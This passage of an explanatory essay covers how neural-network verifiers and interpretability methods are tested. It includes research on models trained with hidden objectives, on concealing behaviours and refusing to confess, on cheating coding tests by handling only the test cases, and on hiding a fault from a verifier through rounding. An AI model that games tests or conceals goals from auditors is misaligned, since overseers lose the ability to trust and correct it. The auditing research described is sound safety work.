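The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. The reported percentages imply that the 2023 version of Marabou returned a false "holds" for 29 of the 206 tasks. Its developers suspected a problem in its interaction with an outside solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned a false "holds" for ten tasks in one of their two modes.

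Both tools failed on the same ten tasks because they used the same library to calculate limits. The affected networks contained a layer that slides a window over the data and averages the numbers inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, which wasn't true of these networks. A tester comparing the two tools would have seen perfect agreement. Correlated failures usually come from similar mistakes made separately, but here the tools shared the faulty code. The library's developers have since fixed it.

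In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every task had a counterexample. That makes any "holds" an obvious mistake, but a developer who knows this can avoid mistakes by never returning "holds" on the benchmark. The 2026 version had 60 tasks, and several tools returned "holds" for 14 of them without anyone refuting it. Here are the results:

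| Tool | Accepted as "holds" | Accepted as counterexample | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

Vibecheck scored more points than α,β-CROWN despite settling six fewer tasks, because α,β-CROWN lost 150 points to its one penalty. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the 2025 benchmark, so its success at finding the counterexamples is less impressive than it looks. Publishing a benchmark reveals its counterexamples, but testers can use the same method to train new networks with hidden ones.

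### Certificates for "holds"

These tests can show that a verifier has a bug, but they can't show that a particular "holds" verdict is right. A certificate can show this, because a simpler program can check it.

For a logic solver, the certificate is a proof log. Suppose a formula requires all four of these conditions:

1. $p$ or $q$
2. $p$ or not $q$
3. not $p$ or $q$
4. not $p$ or not $q$

The first two conditions together require $p$ to be true, whatever $q$ is. The last two likewise require $p$ to be false. The solver records these two deductions and the contradiction between them, and the checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones.

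If the formula contains numbers, the checker also needs rules for arithmetic. For example, it must accept that $x \geq 3$ and $x \leq 2$ contradict each other. These extra rules make the checker larger and more likely to contain faults. In response, researchers have worked on a common proof format, Alethe, and a verified checker, Logos, both of which *Sundance* (2026) cites.

Neural-network verifiers can also produce proofs. For the network with two maximums, the proof would list the two cases and the lower limit of 0.5 in each. A checker would confirm that the cases cover every $x$ from −1 to 1 and recalculate the limits. Some verifiers already produce proofs that another program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each method works only with a particular verifier. VNN-COMP's organisers want to require proofs in the longer term, but in 2026 they still accepted "holds" without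 one.

Lean's designers built it around a small checker called the kernel. People and AI systems can use any method to find a proof, but the kernel has to accept every step. A fault elsewhere in Lean may prevent someone from finishing a proof, but it shouldn't make the kernel accept a wrong one. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs a good task for language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof they produce.

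*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved the theorem in 11 days by writing 13 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Anthropic then rechecked all 29,511 theorems on which the result depends and ran the proof through a second, independently written kernel, which served as a pseudo-oracle for the first. The company also confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms, since anyone can prove anything in Lean by adding a false assumption.

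### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proving properties of ordinary software has usually taken experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to repair some libraries before their proofs could succeed.

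The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes each library through small test programs. Anthropic's proofs cover the same kind of test program, but for every input up to a set size, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

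The proofs show that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. In effect, they extend an implicit oracle to all of these inputs, but like that oracle, they can miss wrong outputs. For example, one could prove that the calendar program with the thirteenth element never crashes, even though it gets most months wrong.

### When the property or the model is wrong

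Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it is given. For example, a version of isLeapYear that always returns false satisfies the property that every reported leap year is divisible by 4. A stronger property would rule this version out, but somebody has to notice that the stronger property is missing. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, and Anthropic could compare Claude's version of that statement with one already in Lean's mathematical library. Most software has no such standard statement of what it should do.

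The usual property for image classifiers has a similar gap. It requires the network's answer to stay the same when the image changes slightly, but many definitions compare against the network's own answer for the original image, which may be wrong. A classifier therefore has the property if it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in the original image and every slightly altered version, or if it gives the same answer for every image.

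Deciding which changes should count as small is even harder for text. One VNN-COMP benchmark represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. Its designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and required the network to give the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that may not correspond to any sentence. But a rewording the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

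The program in the proof may also differ from the one people run. Anthropic's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running in a simplified model of that processor and the Linux operating system. If the model leaves out something that matters, or someone compiles the library for another processor, the guarantee may not hold. CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, had this kind of problem when its description of the target machine left out a limit.

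Klinger and colleagues found a version of this in three of their analysers, which examine a program after a compiler has optimised it. Suppose a C program reads a variable that it never set. The language allows any result, so the compiler may treat the variable as 0. The analyser then returns "safe", though the program can fail when compiled differently. They asked 12 professional programmers about three such programs, and for each one, ten considered it unsafe.

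### Rounding errors

Many neural network verifiers ignore floating-point rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit the resulting errors to violate a verified property.

They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in small photographs. A verifier called MIPVerify had proved, for each test image, that no small change would alter the network's answer. Jia and Rinard then did the following:

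1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove the property. Any darker, and the proof fails.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random adjustments to the changed image, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep those that bring the network closer still.

The answer should never change in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors sometimes changed it. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of the two collections on five ways of running the network, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. They got the answer to change in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method for graphics processors, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these.

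All five methods are supposed to compute the same network, but each has its own rounding errors and therefore its own counterexamples. VNN-COMP's fixed software makes the organisers' decisions repeatable, but a borderline counterexample may still work on one computer and not on another because of rounding differences.

One remedy is to leave a safety margin, for example by proving the property for changes of up to 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999. This would probably prevent many accidents, but Jia and Rinard argue that it guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin.

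CROWN, a less precise verifier, happened to have some margin built in. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard still defeated it by designing the network themselves. They included a unit whose exact output is always 0 for the permitted inputs, and had the network compare that output with 0.0000001. CROWN proved that the network's answer could never change, but rounding errors pushed the unit's output above the threshold under all five methods. Someone who submits a network for approval could hide a fault this way.

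To close the gap, the proof has to cover the arithmetic the computer does. A verifier can round every limit in the cautious direction and allow for the network's own rounding errors, but the result then applies only to a particular way of running the network. Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but both the verifier and the network would have to use it, and it is probably too slow.

Another option is to restrict the numbers in the network. Suppose every value entering a layer is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight is a multiple of $s_1$. Then the exact result of multiplying and adding them is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If rounding never changes the result by more than $E$, and

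$$s_0 s_1 > 2E$$

then the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ is always the exact answer. The computer can round to that multiple and remove the error completely, so the verifier and the network agree however the computer orders its additions. In 2020, though, researchers knew much less about training such networks to resist small changes than about training ordinary ones.

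## Which substitutes work for interpretability methods?

Whether a network has a stated property is a question with a right answer, even when no verifier can find it. Interpretability methods try to explain what a network computes or represents internally, and it is less clear what makes such an explanation correct. Most tests of these methods concern one of three outputs:

- An importance map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the network's answer. For a photograph, the map colours the pixels. For a loan application, it ranks entries such as salary and debt.
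- A circuit is a subnetwork, a set of units and connections that supposedly performs a particular task.
- A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that supposedly stands for something, such as a legal citation.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes another network's activity as a mixture of a few patterns. If $x$ is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a word, the autoencoder looks for

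$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here each $d_j$ is one of many thousands of patterns, and $z_j$ measures how strongly it is present. For each word, almost all the $z_j$ are zero, so a researcher has only a few patterns to interpret.

Crashes reveal little about whether any of these methods explains the network correctly. A crash may expose a bug in the software that draws a map or searches for a circuit. But a method that explains the network wrongly normally runs without crashing, and its output looks like any other map, circuit or feature.

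A better check is hard to build because nobody knows the true explanation of a large network, and several explanations may fit it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this ambiguity as a deeper problem than estimation error. More data and better statistics can make an estimate more precise, but they can't distinguish between explanations that fit all the evidence equally well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as an open question whether such explanations have an objective ground truth.

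### One small network, 45,543 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough for them to try every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. A programmer could write XOR in several ways, including

$$(a \vee b) \wedge \neg(a \wedge b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a \wedge \neg b) \vee (b \wedge \neg a)$$

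The formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, then $a \vee b$ and $a \wedge b$ are both true, while $a \wedge \neg b$ and $b \wedge \neg a$ are both false. Anyone who could see the intermediate steps of an ordinary program would know which formula it used. In a network, those steps are numbers that a researcher has to interpret.

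Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read every unit in a circuit as a logical step, such as "$a$ or $b$", consistent with the unit's activity. The circuits averaged about 536 such readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden units.

Increasing each layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

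XOR has only four possible inputs, so different circuits can easily agree on all of them. Many valid circuits can remain even on a harder task, though it might rule out more of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The test shows that a circuit can do the task by itself, but not that the whole network relies on it. It is therefore a reasonable oracle for the claim "this circuit is enough" but an unsound one for "this is how the network does it". Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

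### When does disagreement show an error?

Many people who use importance maps already compare methods, much as a tester uses a pseudo-oracle. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees cared most about which entries came out on top. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured how many of the top $k$ entries two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

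$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method explains a rejected loan by salary, debt and age, in that order, and another by debt, bankruptcy and salary. They share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure that also requires each shared feature to have the same rank gives 0.

Six popular explanation methods often disagreed on real data. Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

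Two methods can give different results and both be right if they measure different things. Suppose a network flags a payment if it is unusually large or goes to a new country, and a particular payment meets both conditions. A method that removes one fact at a time gives each an importance of 0, because the other fact is enough for the network to flag the payment. A method that divides the credit between the facts gives each 1/2. But if two methods are meant to calculate the same quantity and get different results, at least one is wrong, as with the seismic packages.

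Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Developers can therefore increase agreement without showing that any method is accurate.

### Features that appear in only one run

A researcher can also run the same method twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the directions of their patterns were within about 46 degrees of each other.

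Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 features from the model Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine of them, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well where the feature would be active. Any single autoencoder therefore misses some interpretable features. This contradicts the claim that one autoencoder's features are a complete list of the concepts in a model, but it doesn't show that a particular feature is wrong.

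*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. Features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reproduce the model's activity and predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of the text. As a group, however, they often covered the same range of activity in every run but divided it up differently, much as two surveyors can locate any point in the same field using grids set at different angles.

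Circuits also change between runs. A standard test task asks a language model to complete a sentence like "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". The task is the same whichever names are used, so changing them shouldn't change the circuit. This is a metamorphic relation, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a popular circuit-finding program, EAP, violates it. Another program, ACDC, found substantially different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the parts of each layer.

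The violation shows that EAP doesn't find one circuit that explains the task for all names, but it can't show whether the program made a mistake or picked one of many valid circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that the importance of a connection varies between inputs even when researchers calculate it exactly, so a better approximation wouldn't remove all the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a variant of EAP that finds more consistent circuits across samples of prompts without making them less faithful to the model.

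The circuits aren't arbitrary either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices in the analysis, such as the success measure or the prompt wording. The circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for randomly chosen circuits of the same size.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

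A similar check works for neural networks, and it needs no ground truth. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to importance maps in 2018:

1. Use the method to explain a trained network's answer.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers.
3. Run the method again on the same input.
4. Compare the explanations. If they are nearly the same, the method isn't showing what the network learned.

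According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some importance maps still looked plausible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. A map may highlight a bird in a photograph simply because the bird has sharp edges, and a person who expects the network to use the bird will find the map convincing.

The test is only a partial oracle. A method that coloured pixels according to scrambled weights would pass, because its meaningless map would change with the weights. The test can also fail a sound method. A random network still computes something and passes on information about its input, so an explanation of it may be correct. For example, if a random network and a trained one both respond to edges, a good method should report edges for both.

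Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and copies of these models with randomised weights. For each feature, another language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. That model then saw passages with certain words marked and had to use the description to identify which passages were marked correctly.

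In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores. A control that gave a word a new random representation each time it appeared scored close to chance. In small models, the trained network did better, which agrees with earlier research on a one-layer model.

Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, though they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

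Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, for example, each pattern had to stay close to its random starting direction while the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| What the score measures | Partly random | Fully trained |
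|---|---|---|
| how much of the model's activity the autoencoder reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| how well descriptions match the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| how well single features identify known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| how precisely researchers can use features to edit the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An autoencoder can get most of a 0.90 score for its descriptions without learning the patterns, so researchers can use the random version's score as a baseline for a new autoencoder.

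### Changing the network's internals

An explanation of a network's internal steps should predict what will happen if someone changes one of them. Suppose a researcher believes that the XOR network uses the formula $(a \vee b) \wedge \neg(a \wedge b)$, and that a particular unit stores the value of $a \wedge b$. The researcher can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and record how active the unit is. According to the explanation, this activity stands for "true".
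2. Run the network on $a = 0$, $b = 1$, but set the unit to the recorded activity.
3. Work out what the formula would give after the same change. Now $a \vee b$ is true and so is $a \wedge b$, which makes the answer 0 instead of the usual 1.
4. Check whether the network also returns 0.

The score is the share of such swaps for which the network and the formula agree. This test is stricter than comparing final answers because it involves the intermediate steps. But Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms for XOR on one network, and both got perfect scores. They found 159 ways in total to match steps of the algorithms to units in the network.

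The score also depends on how freely the researcher may translate between activity and meaning. The translation here was simple, with high activity in one unit meaning "true". If a researcher may use any mathematical function of all the units, the test becomes almost meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a translation can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, even random networks got nearly perfect scores. Allowing only simple translations prevents this, but may rule out a correct explanation if the network stores information in a complicated way.

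Other tests remove a component and check whether the answer changes, but they can miss a component that matters. In the payment example, suppose one part of the network detects large amounts and another detects new countries. If a payment meets both conditions, the network still flags it after a researcher removes only one of the parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed part.

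*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the direction of a test also affects which components it finds. If a task needs every component in a chain, damaging any one of them ruins the answer, so damaging each in turn finds them all. Starting with a damaged network and restoring one component at a time finds only the one that produces the output, because restoring any other leaves the chain broken.

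A change can also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Méloux and colleagues discuss, warned that such a change may activate a dormant pathway, so that the answer changes as predicted but through a part of the network that normally plays no role. Other researchers replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Both can be true, because a pathway can be useful for control even if the network doesn't normally use it.

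### Can the test prefer a worse circuit?

To test a circuit in a language model, researchers usually keep the circuit's connections and replace the signals on all the others with averages, zeros, or signals from another prompt. If the output stays close to the full model's, the circuit scores high on faithfulness.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits. They took published circuits for four tasks and made variants of the same size by swapping some connections for others. For each pair of circuits, they compared the faithfulness scores with how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For one task, choosing a year later than a given one, they counted correct answers instead. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

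Faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs, depending on the task, when the replacement signals came from other prompts. It misranked 53.4% of the pairs for the task about years when the replacements were zeros. Among circuits found by existing search programs, the rate was between 13.2% and 24.4% even with signals from other prompts. A better search program wouldn't solve this, because it would still choose circuits by the same score.

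Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacement signals, which give components inside the circuit unusual inputs. A circuit may score well because it handles those inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 cases they selected.

These percentages measure disagreement between two imperfect tests, not errors against the truth, because Geng and colleagues also replaced outside signals with ones from other prompts when deciding which circuit was better. Some misrankings may also arise because faithfulness compares the probabilities of all possible answers, while the other test uses only the answer chosen. Still, switching to zeros had a large effect, which shows that a researcher's choice of replacement can determine which circuit is judged better.

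### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can get a known answer by building the network themselves, as in verifier benchmarks with planted counterexamples. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The compiler determines which part of the network performs each step, so researchers know the circuit beforehand.

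Compiled networks may be much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench also starts from a known program, but trains a network to carry out its steps. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes these trained networks as more realistic. It also notes that both collections test whether a method can locate a circuit, not whether a researcher has correctly explained what each component does.

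Geng and colleagues also ran their comparison on ten InterpBench tasks. The known circuits reproduced between 97% and 100% of the full models' answers. But on one task, when the researchers replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros, faithfulness scores put the known circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 72% of comparisons. In these cases, the higher-ranked circuit did worse by an average of 61 percentage points. Knowing the circuit allowed the researchers to find this fault in faithfulness, a test that researchers use when the circuit is unknown.

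MIB, a larger benchmark from 2025, also covers ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB has to score proposed circuits by intervening in the model, and its results may depend on the kind of replacement activations it uses.

Korznikov and colleagues did something similar for features. They invented 3,200 patterns and mixed about 20 at a time to produce artificial activity, then trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three found only 7% to 9% of the patterns, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

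When all the patterns were equally common, the best type of autoencoder, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered 3 out of 3,200, although it reproduced about two thirds of the variation in activity. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce much of the activity without finding the patterns that generated it. These experiments assumed that activity is a mixture of separate patterns. If that is only roughly true of language models, the recovery rates may not apply to them.

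### Models with planted behaviours

Another approach is to train a behaviour into a language model and see whether someone can discover it with a given tool. This resembles seeding a fault in a program, except that the researchers may also train the model to conceal the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that they knew nothing about. Its hidden objective was to give answers that would be rated highly by the systems that score models during training. Three teams discovered this, but they had several tools, including sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

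In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end, succeeding if any was right.

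With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tools did not examine the model's internals. One used a second language model to write varied opening passages, which the target model then continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less, and their benefit depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

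They did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this through conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, after seeing features related to AI policy and criticism of government. But two of the tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so it was not an independent test.

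AuditBench measures a tool together with the agent using it, so a tool can have a low success rate even when it gives correct information. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. The autoencoder found features for programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never discovered the cheating.

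### The training method affects the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether a tool's success depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

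The tools' success still varied widely. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Despite its name, it is not a test oracle, since its answers may be wrong. With its help, an investigator identified the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on answers written by the original ones. The new models learned the same behaviours, but the investigator's success rate on them fell to 16.3%.

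This may be because researchers usually plant behaviours with unnatural training data, which leaves traces that a tool can detect. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers may not have these traces. The behaviour was also harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed it into a normal stage of the model's training. The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour, tool or underlying model, so researchers can't just use the hardest method for every test. The models were small, though, and the behaviours were much simpler than deception.

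*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check more than whether the behaviour is present. A model that has lost its general abilities, for example, reveals little about how capable models normally work.

### Do the tools work on ordinary models?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

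```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function returns a whole number from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, so the original names apparently caused the errors.

The true cause of such a mistake is usually unknown, but anyone can change the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues used such changes to create a test with known answers. An AI agent read a conversation and had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the change altered the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it altered the rate by 15 points or less. The researchers left out changes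 with effects in between.

Some agents could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in words. All three had previously helped investigators find planted behaviours, but here none improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

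Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted behaviours are easier to investigate. In one common test, researchers train a model to keep a word secret, and an investigator can find the word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. A pair of names in the prompt caused Gemma's mistake, so there was no such sign. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

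Planted clues have given a misleading picture of other methods too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making models' written reasoning a better guide to their behaviour. The improvement was 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the question, but only 2 points on a more general set.

Some researchers argue that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

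The test didn't cover interventions or methods that trace circuits. The agents could read the target model's activity but not change it, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment. People need interpretability tools most when no change to the prompt can settle the question, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for these harder ones.
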